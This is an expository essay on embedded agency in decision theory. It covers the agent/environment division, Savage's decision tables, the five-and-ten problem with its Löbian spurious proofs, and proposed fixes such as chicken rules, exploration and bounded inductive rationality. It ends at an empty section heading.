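# Dualistic and Embedded Agency: How Decision Problems Presuppose a Division Between Agent and World

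## Choosing from outside a problem and from inside it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a machine, ought to choose among its available actions. Most of its models describe *dualistic* agents, which are separate from their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, like someone playing chess on a screen. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Every actual person, animal and robot is embedded, so anyone who models one dualistically must first make an agent/environment division by deciding which part of the situation counts as the agent and which part as everything else.

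The contrast in these terms comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The claim examined here, also from that survey, is that anyone who can try out different agents in a decision problem has already done most of the work by dividing the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it.

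### A decision as a table

The standard way to write down a decision goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). Savage defines a *state* as a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, a *consequence* as anything that may happen to the person choosing, and an *act* as a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

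In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage described the consequences only in words. To compare the options numerically, suppose the cook puts the chance that the egg is rotten at one in five and gives each consequence a utility, which is a score for how much she wants it.

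| Act | Egg is good (0.8) | Egg is rotten (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet: 10 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost: 7 | five-egg omelet: 8 | 7.2 |

The last column averages the two scores in each row, weighted by the chances of the two states. For the saucer it is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. The table now defines a function V from acts to numbers, with V(bowl) = 8.0, V(saucer) = 8.6 and V(throw away) = 7.2. Choosing means finding the act with the highest V. Mathematicians write this operation as argmax, and here it returns the saucer. If the cook thought only one egg in ten was rotten, the bowl would score 9.0 and the saucer 8.8, so she should choose the bowl.

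The table has all three rows whichever act the cook goes on to perform. Whoever fills it in has to take particular care with the columns, because each must stand for something that the choice does not influence. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gets this wrong. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His arithmetic is correct given "pass" and "fail" as the columns, but he shouldn't use those columns, because studying affects whether he passes.

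The remedy is to find columns that the choice does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Length of life cannot be a state, because smoking shortens it, so Savage would need states that describe how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco. In one such state, the smoker would live to ninety with or without cigarettes, while in another, the smoker would live to ninety without them but only to sixty with them. Each column is therefore a set of claims about what would happen under each act, and the modeller must supply these claims before the smoker chooses. The entry objects to this for a separate reason, which is that Savage hoped to infer a person's beliefs from her preferences, but the modeller needs some of those beliefs to set up the table.

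Savage considered avoiding the trouble by making the states complete. The largest thing a person might be uncertain about is the entire history of the universe, past, present and future, and Savage admitted to some temptation to take that as the world once and for all. Savage's objection was that the idea is too vague. A more important objection here is that the future history of the universe includes what the cook does with the egg. A column that describes a universe in which she uses the saucer cannot sensibly be combined with a row in which she uses the bowl. So the table works only if whoever draws it up leaves the act out of the states. Savage recommended working with small worlds cut to fit the problem, and conceded that selecting them "may be a matter of judgment and experience" with no sharp general rules.

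### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the two kinds of agent with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of presses would produce. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

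Alexei chooses a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. For example, he might go left if the door opens and look for a key if it stays shut. This is the same kind of decision as the omelet. Savage had already proposed treating the choice of a whole plan as a single decision, with acts such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that ends in disaster. Alexei's table has far more rows, but argmax runs over them as before. Demski and Garrabrant's formal counterpart to Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which no computer could run.

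Emmy has no controller. In *Embedded Agents*, the 2018 post that introduced the pair, Demski and Garrabrant describe her as "playing real life". Her environment contains her, so her action is a fact about that environment, like the weather, and she can reason about it as she can about any other fact. But she will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick an action that is better than the others.

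Demski and Garrabrant give four marks of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined inputs and outputs, it is smaller than its environment and so cannot carry an exact model of it, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. The first mark is the subject here, and the others are discussed only where they bear on it. For example, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, in which case its output no longer enters the world at a single place.

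### A fact where argmax needs a function

Argmax takes a function that assigns a number to every act and returns the act with the highest number. Suppose Emmy is the cook, and the complete history of the morning is that she broke the egg into the saucer, found it good, made a six-egg omelet and washed up. That history fills in only one cell of the table. It fills in nothing in the rows for breaking the egg into the bowl or throwing it away, because she did neither. Even if Emmy knew every detail of the history, she would still have only that one cell. Demski and Garrabrant say that her environment is not of type "function", and that nobody can yet state what optimization is for such an agent without a type error, the programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of object.

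*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference mathematically exact by distinguishing two kinds of model. A model of the environment takes any sequence of future actions as input and gives the probabilities of future observations. A model of the agent and environment running together gives the probabilities of whole sequences of actions and observations. Because no one supplies the actions from outside, the paper treats this second model as a channel with no real input, and it cites embedded agency as the inspiration for it.

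Their example is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that the agent can observe only through noisy readings. One action resets the bit at random, and the other holds it fixed. A model of the environment alone needs infinitely many internal states, because it has to cover an agent that holds the bit for any number of steps and grows surer of its value with each reading. Then they add a simple controller that resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. The joint process of controller and environment needs only finitely many states, because long runs of holding never occur.

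Describing only the joint process loses information about the environment. If the environment were replaced by one that behaves the same way for two holds in a row but erratically on the third, the joint process would be unchanged, because this controller never holds three times in a row. Somebody who knew the joint process perfectly could not tell the two environments apart or say what a third hold would lead to, and Emmy is in the same position with regard to the bowl.

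### What would have happened

An obvious reply is that the laws of Emmy's world also cover cases that never arise. If she knows some physics and some cookery, she can work out what the bowl would have led to. People do reason this way, and their conclusions are *counterfactuals*, claims about what would happen if something were otherwise, here if the agent acted differently.

The laws alone do not settle these claims, however. They take a complete earlier condition of the world to a later one, and "Emmy uses the bowl" is not a complete condition. To make room for the different act, we have to change the actual history somewhere and keep the rest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses. The claim that the match would have lit if struck is true only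 if we hold fixed that the match is dry and that there is oxygen in the room. Yet we cannot hold every other actual fact fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that would still have held had someone struck the match, but saw that this is circular, because it explains one counterfactual by means of others.

With a match, common sense usually settles what else would change. Emmy is a harder case because her own workings are among the background facts. Suppose she is a computer program whose code, run on this morning's data, leads her to use the saucer. In a history where she uses the bowl, either her code is different, the machine has misfired, or the same code has produced a different result from the same data, which is a contradiction in arithmetic. What else would change depends on which of these we assume. Savage remarked in a footnote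 that a perfectly logical person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a procedure can decide. If Emmy were that logical and knew her code and her data, she would know what she was going to do before comparing her options.

### Two ways to value an act

Philosophers have two main rules for valuing an act when the states may be correlated with it. *Evidential decision theory* is the rule to choose the act whose performance would be the best news to the agent. An evidential theorist weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. *Causal decision theory* is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version, a causal theorist weights each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. The student should study under either rule.

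The evidential and causal rules disagree when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause. Suppose two people who think exactly alike sit in separate rooms, each deciding whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If one player is 95 per cent sure that the other will choose as she does, then under the evidential rule cooperating has an expected value of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and defecting 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. Under the causal rule, the other player's choice has a fixed probability that she cannot affect, and defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever that probability is. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), who call dualistic agents "decoupled" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, favour cooperation for embedded agents, because an agent that predicts its own actions along with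 the rest of the world will take its own choice as evidence about its double. Causal theorists reply that cooperating produces a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring that outcome about.

The evidential rule needs no function from acts to outcomes, only one set of probabilities over everything, including Emmy's own acts, so it seems to suit her better. Richard Jeffrey built the theory this way in 1965. In his system an act is a proposition like "it will rain", except that the agent can make it true, and she weighs it almost as an onlooker would. But the probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, so it is undefined when the act has probability zero. Jeffrey left such propositions out of the agent's preferences. If Emmy is certain that she will use the saucer, the evidential rule therefore assigns no value to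 using the bowl. The causal rule can still assign one, if she already has the counterfactual about what using the bowl would have led to.

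## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that proves it should take less

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to show what can go wrong when an agent treats its own action as one more fact about the world. The agent knows everything about the situation, including its own program. An outsider can easily see that it should take the $10, yet several reasonable ways of programming the agent lead it to take the $5.

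### Dividing by zero

The evidential rule already fails here if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, just as it failed to value the bowl for Emmy. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 is then 0/0, so the comparison that would reveal the agent's mistake is undefined.

An agent can become this certain just by knowing enough, as Emmy would if she were perfectly logical and knew her code and data. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. Once the agent's description of that environment is accurate enough, every action except the one it will take has probability zero. More recent models have the same problem. The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues evaluates its actions using conditional probabilities, which are undefined wherever the agent's model of itself rules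 out an action that its policy may take.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Logic seems to offer a way around the division, because one can prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" without knowing which bill the agent takes. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, designed an agent on this principle in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). Slepnev's world consists of two programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns a utility. The world() program is a *closed program*, meaning it has no parameters and its code alone determines its output. The agent can read the code of both programs.

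The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", for various actions A and utilities U. It then performs the action A from the proved sentence with the highest U. In the five-and-ten problem, it can prove by reading world() that taking the $5 implies a utility of 5 and that taking the $10 implies a utility of 10, so it takes the $10.

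An obvious worry about this method is that every "implies" sentence about an action the agent does not take is true, whatever utility it mentions. This is because, in logic, an "implies" sentence is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. For example, if the agent takes the $10, it is true that taking the $5 implies a utility of a million.

Slepnev argued that this should do no harm. If the agent could prove that it will not take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $5 implies any utility, including a million. It would then take the $5 to get the million, contradicting its proof. This cannot happen if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so the agent can prove only one utility for each action, the sensible one. Readers asked in the comments why the agent could not follow the same argument, conclude that it will take the $10, and so prove that it will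 not take the $5. Their answer was that the agent would first have to prove its own axioms consistent, which it cannot do.

The argument works only if the search reaches the million. An agent that stops sooner may prove something discouraging about an action, act on that proof, and never reach the sentence that would have exposed the contradiction. Another comment under the post gave an early example of a related problem. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent gets its mathematical beliefs from a faulty source and believes that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It will choose action 2, and both beliefs will be true.

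### Proving that the $10 is worth nothing

Demski and Garrabrant give a pair of programs in which the failure actually occurs. In outline, with the arrow standing for "implies", they are:

```
A():  look, up to a time limit, for a proof of
          (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
      if there is one, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

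U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent A searches for a proof that the $5 is better than the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, A finds a proof and takes the $5, even though the $5 is not better and we would expect the search to fail.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If □P means "P is provable in the system", the theorem is that whenever the system proves □P → P, it also proves P. The formula □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Anyone who trusts the system will accept this for every P, so it is surprising that the system can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

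Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose P has a proof, short enough for A's search to reach.
2. P has the form that A is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. So the search succeeds, and A returns 5.
3. Because A returns 5, U returns 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Because A returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. An implication with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
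5. P is therefore true if it is provable. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. Given enough time, A finds the proof and returns 5.

Every step is valid and P is true. A has found a *spurious proof*, which is a valid proof that an action has bad results, available only because the agent will not take that action. Further thought does not help A, because acting on the proof makes its conclusion true.

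Slepnev later credited Benja Fallenstein with being the first to see that spurious proofs were a problem for agents of this type. He constructed an example, writing as cousin_it, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of proposals these agents belong to.) In the example, a separate program gives the agent a proof. The agent checks it and, if it validly shows some action to be best, performs that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The separate program searches all possible proofs for one that concludes that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. It finds one, by the same use of Löb's theorem. The proof is valid, so it passes the agent's check, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these agents with Slepnev, commented that the program differs from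 an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because their agent does not treat the two bills alike. A proof can only make it take the $5, while it takes the $10 by default. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the argument depends on this asymmetry. A fairer agent would stop as soon as it could prove either bill better. For step 2 to hold for that agent, the existence of a proof of P is not enough. The agent must reach that proof before any proof in favour of the $10, and it must be able to prove that it will. The objection is right that such agents need to prove this, but some of them can prove it.

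Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when an even-handed agent goes wrong. For each action, his agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order that it knows and records the first one it can prove the action leads to. It then performs the action with the highest recorded utility. To avoid endless searches, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and so whether any given sentence has a proof.

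The agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which utility it tries first for each action. Suppose it first tries 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. If it could prove that it will not take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to 0. It would then record 0 for the $10, the first value it tries, and 5 for the $5, so it would take the $5. So if "the agent does not take the $10" is provable, it is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent does not take the $10. If the agent had first tried 10 for the $10 bill, it would have taken the $10.

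A natural response is for the agent to check the shortest proofs first. This works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where a few lines are enough to prove that each bill brings its face value. But cousin_it pointed out that it can fail if the world runs a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. A direct proof that the better action pays 10 has to work through the calculation, while a spurious proof that it pays badly needs only the fact that the agent will not take that action, so it can be much shorter. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about a world that behaves just like the simple one but is harder to predict. If the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, a spurious proof may lead the agent to the correct action by luck.

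### Uncertainty about the hardware

An agent running on a real machine can't be certain what it will do, even if it knows its source code perfectly, because a component can always fail. Every action therefore has some probability above zero, so conditioning on an action no longer means dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that a small doubt often doesn't block the spurious proof, since an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still work through the whole argument on the assumption that it does. They also reply that the doubt makes the conditional probabilities defined but doesn't make them sensible. Suppose an agent takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which happens one time in a million, and suppose repairing the damage costs $100. Given that the agent takes the $10, the probability that its circuits are damaged is 1. It therefore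 values taking the $10 at 10 − 100 = −$90 and takes the $5, and because it reasons this way, it takes the $10 only when damaged.

Soares and Fallenstein used a similar case in 2015. Their agent is almost certain to choose the worse action and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it assumes it is about to choose the best action, it would pay a large sum to be reset. They attribute this to the conditional probability, which reflects whatever could in fact make the agent act that way. Possible circuit faults are irrelevant to an agent asking what would happen if it took the $10.

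### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

Nesov suggested a stranger repair, in which the agent immediately performs any action that it can prove it will not perform. Slepnev, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent has a halting oracle and works in three stages:

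1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves the action leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev proved that this agent succeeds in Newcomb's problem and noted that the proof carries over easily to other simple cases. In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove from the code of the world alone that taking the $5 brings 5 and taking the $10 brings 10. Suppose it could also prove the spurious sentence that taking the $10 brings 0. Since taking the $10 cannot bring both 10 and 0, the system could then prove that the agent does not take it. But under the rule, that proof would make the agent take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only truths, it does not prove the spurious sentence, and the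 agent takes the $10 because it provably brings more than the $5.

Of all the repairs for agents that search for proofs, this one is backed by the strongest result. Benson-Tilsen showed that starting with the highest possible utility for every action is the only search order that guarantees the even-handed agents described above the best available outcome, whatever the payoffs. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule. If such an agent could prove that it would not take an action, it would record the highest possible utility for that action, and would then take some action it had proved it would not take.

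Benson-Tilsen objects that the repaired agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and that nobody knows whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly from proofs to probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action it assigns probability zero may end up giving that action an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Slepnev's version also needs an oracle that nobody can build, and it doesn't handle the case where the system proves no utility for one of the actions.

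### Exploring at random

Most agents cannot prove what their actions lead to and have to learn it from experience. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that the five-and-ten problem affects these agents too. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by simulating a market, in which traders bet on the sentences and gain or lose wealth as the sentences are proved or disproved. In the paper's example, an agent using a logical inductor repeatedly chooses between the two bills, each time taking the one for which its market predicts the higher payoff.

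Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to push the prediction for the $10 below the prediction for the $5. The agent then takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 prove accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because they were conditional on the agent taking the $10. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same in every later round. In the discussion below the post, a commenter notes that a logical inductor can avoid this problem if it treats whatever it has already proved as certain. But Garrabrant is concerned with cases where the agent has no such proof and must generalise from what it has seen.

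The usual remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. Eventually it tries the $10, the trader has to pay, and from then on the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it would treat the exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the ordinary ones. They suggest a rule that if the agent is too sure it will take an action, it takes a different one. This is close to Nesov's rule, with probabilities in place of proofs.

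Even rare random actions could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. A deeper problem is that an agent learns from exploration what happens when it acts unpredictably, and the same action may have different consequences when it is the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer judges character very well, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if sure of getting away with it. A random theft may go well for the agent, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or may see no point in punishing a freak event. The agent learns from such thefts that stealing has good results. If it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer recognizes this and does not hire it.

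Garrabrant works through a version with the two bills. The agent gets the money it takes, plus a much larger bonus if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The bonus might be $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent is about to explore.

| What the agent usually does | Bonus, roughly | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
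|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | $100 | $105 | $110 |
| Takes the $10 | $0 | $5 | $10 |

Whatever its habit, the agent finds that taking the $10 earns it $5 more than taking the $5 in the same round. So it settles on the $10 and earns about $10 a round, when a habit of taking the $5 would have earned about $105. Its observations are accurate, but none shows what changing the habit would do, because the predictor's expectation stays the same while the agent explores.

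### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a more recent repair that does solve the five-and-ten problem, at least for an agent that faces it repeatedly. The repair doesn't use any figure for the reward an untaken option would have given. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives a reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward.

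On this account, an agent is rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by repeatedly following its recommendation, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

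With the two bills, one hypothesis recommends the $10 every time and promises $10. Whenever the agent tests it, the agent receives exactly $10, so the shortfall stays at zero and the agent never has grounds to reject the hypothesis for good. From some round on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least $10. Its estimates cannot exceed its earnings on average, so it must earn an average of $10 a round in the long run, which requires taking the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Because the agent has to test the hypothesis that promises more, a belief that the $10 is worthless cannot survive by going untested, the way the trader's bets did in the logical inductor.

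Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if their agent can easily identify, in every round, an option that pays at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it, then in the limit the agent's average earnings are at least the average of those amounts. This holds even in a problem built to defeat prediction, where one option always pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it does not. An agent that could work out every logical consequence of its beliefs would face a contradiction, because knowing which option it will choose always makes the other look better. Their agent learns to take the certain 1/2.

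Such agents can also be built. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among its hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis cannot bid more than it owns, so one that habitually promises too much runs out of money, though a small regular allowance lets it bid again occasionally. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. It does not have to randomise, so a predictor that can run its code may foresee the tests, whereas the interviewer could not foresee a random theft.

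The guarantee covers only long-run averages over repeated decisions, and a new agent may get many early choices wrong. If it faces the choice between the two bills only once, it may still take the $5.

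## The hole left for the agent: what an outside description already supplies

A reader of the five-and-ten problem can see that the agent should take the $10 without using a halting oracle or an auction, yet it is hard to write a program that reliably reaches the same conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the reader is outside the problem and has it in the form of a function that takes an agent and returns an outcome, while the agent is inside the problem and cannot observe any such function.

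Demski and Garrabrant point out that they presented the problem by first describing the two bills and then supplying an agent. When that agent did badly, they could consider another one. Solving a decision problem in this way means finding an agent that takes the right action when plugged in. But anyone who can plug in different agents has already carved the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which Demski and Garrabrant call most of the work.

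### The argument step by step

Demski and Garrabrant make the argument in a few informal sentences. Its premises are roughly these:

1. To say that an agent has chosen well or badly, we compare what happens with what would happen if a different agent, or a different action, were in its place.
2. The comparison requires a function that gives an outcome for each agent or action we might put there.
3. The world itself has one agent in that place, and it takes one action. A complete description of the world therefore gives one outcome and no function.
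4. So whoever has the function has added something to the description, by deciding which part of the world is the agent and how everything else responds when that part changes.
5. Given the function, all that remains is to find its highest value.
6. An embedded agent has only the world to go on, and nobody has made the addition for it.

Whoever states a decision problem from outside has therefore already solved most of it, and an embedded agent must somehow solve that part for itself. In 2010, a commenter on Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* came close to this point. The commenter had always thought of Slepnev's programs as an ordinary decision problem in which the options are different agents, and then realised that ordinary decision theory already presupposes some notion of what an agent "could" do.

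### The two bills with and without a hole

The program U() in the five-and-ten problem calls the agent A in two places. An outsider can delete both calls and write a variable in their place:

```
U(a):  if a = 10, return 10
       if a = 5, return 5
```

The outsider can now see immediately that U(5) is 5 and U(10) is 10, so the agent should take the $10. The outsider doesn't have to search for proofs, and Löb's theorem cannot cause trouble, because the program no longer contains an agent to prove things about.

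With the agent left in, U() is a closed program with one output, which is 5 if A is the agent that finds the spurious proof. The line "if A() = 10, return 10" is still in the code and gives the output for taking the $10, but the code of A just as firmly fixes A() = 5. To use that line to learn what taking the $10 would bring, a reader has to set aside the code of A while keeping the line, and neither program contains an instruction to do so.

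The commenter who made the remark about "could" also asked what Slepnev's search for proofs added to a simpler method, in which the agent replaces every call to itself with a constant, runs the world program for each constant and returns the constant with the best result. Slepnev conceded that the search added little. It does help when the world depends on the agent less obviously, for example by calling a second program that provably returns the same value. A search for proofs can discover that dependence, but an agent that replaces only the calls bearing its own name will miss it. The simpler method therefore works only if somebody has already marked every place where the world program depends on the agent's choice.

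### Four things the outsider supplies

Turning U() into U(a) is a small edit, but it settles four separate matters, and the outsider could have settled each of them differently.

| What the outsider supplies | In the five-and-ten problem | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the world may be replaced | Both calls to A | One of the calls, or the machine that runs A as well |
| What may replace it | The numbers 5 and 10 | Any program that returns 5 or 10 |
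| What stays fixed when it is replaced | The rest of U | The rest of U, but not the health of the agent's circuits |
| How to score the result | Dollars from this choice | Average earnings over many rounds |

An embedded agent could discover some of this for itself. The first item, which part of the world counts as the agent, may seem the hardest to discover. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement can settle it without a prior choice by the person measuring. In one of their examples, taken from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person feels their way with a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Another example, from Nan Jiang, is a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary may take in the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last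 few layers, and which policy is best can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Their case is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a boundary are defensible, so they haven't shown that every boundary is as good as any other.

Experiments can narrow the choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the setup so that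 the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse starts going left. A rock blocking a pipe fails the test because it does not change when someone widens the pipe. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can use such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

However, the experimenter must begin with a list of variables and a way to measure and set each one, and the result depends on that list. A thermostat does not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. An agent applying the method to itself would also need to know how it would behave under conditions it is not in. It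 might learn something by watching similar agents, as one mouse could by watching others, but it would then have to decide which agents are similar enough.

To learn more about what may replace it, the agent can find out which outputs its hardware can produce, and it can read the world program to check whether anything besides its output matters. Slepnev stressed that constants are adequate replacements provided the world uses only the number the agent returns. If the world inspects the agent's source code or times its deliberation, a program that always returns 10 may fare differently from one that deliberates before returning 10. Slepnev added that no agent could do well in every world of this kind, because a world could single out and penalise any given program.

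An agent may also be able to read its goal in its own code, which is easier than inferring it from behaviour. Abel and colleagues point out that any behaviour is consistent with a goal under which every outcome is equally good, and that one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. But an agent that knows how much it values each outcome still doesn't know how much each action is worth. Garrabrant gives an example in the comments under the 2018 post *Decision Theory*, an early version of this part of the survey. Suppose an agent takes the $10 with probability p, and proves both that p = 1/2 and that its utility is 7.5. Both the formula 5 + 5p and a constant 7.5 fit this result. Garrabrant says that if p only ever has one value, the utility function is undefined unless one divides up the universe so that one can put in other values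 and see what happens.

Of the things an outside description supplies, what stays fixed is the hardest for the agent to work out. The agent can read the whole of U or, more realistically, learn the laws of its world, but neither includes the fact that U stays the same when A's output changes. In the actual world, neither U nor A's output changes. Repeated trials provide evidence only if the agent assumes that what happened when it acted differently before would happen now. The example of the would-be security guard who learned from random thefts shows how that assumption can fail.

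### What follows about outside descriptions

The argument shows that an outside description presupposes a division, but it gives no reason to stop using such descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant need one themselves to say that their agent goes wrong. The agent's proof is valid, its conclusion is true, and the program does what its code specifies. Ian Televan, a commenter on the 2018 post, therefore objected that returning 5 is not a mistake, because nobody defined the program to find the action with the highest utility. Demski answered that the program is flawed as a design because it picks 5 when 10 is better. That judgment comes from comparing U(5) with U(10).

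Slepnev had defended the outside view in 2010, in reply to the commenter who raised the point about "could". The commenter wanted a standard for comparing decision programs, like the one in the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities and every route has a length regardless of which program produces it. Slepnev granted that the agent cannot see where the world ends and the agent begins, "but we can see that!" Otherwise, he said, it would be unclear what a "decision-theoretic problem" means. We can therefore put different agents into the world program and compare what it returns.

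This is compatible with Demski and Garrabrant's argument, because a designer and an agent face different tasks. An engineer choosing software for a robot can install one program, watch the robot, and then install another. For her, the hole is a place in the robot's memory that she can fill in different ways. The program she installs cannot do this, because it has to choose an action while being the program that is already there.

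How much work remains after the agent is separated from the world depends on the problem. Choosing between two bills takes almost no work once U(a) is known. A travelling salesman with 20 cities has about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible round trips, so somebody who knows how to compute the length of each still has nearly all the computing to do. The claim that the division is most of the work is therefore more convincing as a claim about what is hard to understand than about what is hard to compute. Mathematicians know what it means to search for the best input to a function, even when the search is too long to carry out, but they have no agreed account of how an agent should get the function from a world that contains the agent.

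Another commenter, Abe Dillon, argued that the boundary is clear, because a processor has a definite number of pins, a person has a definite number of motor neurons, and an agent is whatever it controls. A commenter called dxu replied that inputs and outputs do not appear in the laws of physics, and that these labels stop being accurate when something damages the hardware or when an adversary learns from the heat it gives off. Dillon compared the labels to the ideal gas law, which engineers use every day although no real gas obeys it. This is a fair defence of using a boundary where it works, but counting the pins would not have helped the agent with the two bills. Its output was clear, but it reasoned badly about the world in which that output was different.

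### If the agent makes its counterfactuals up
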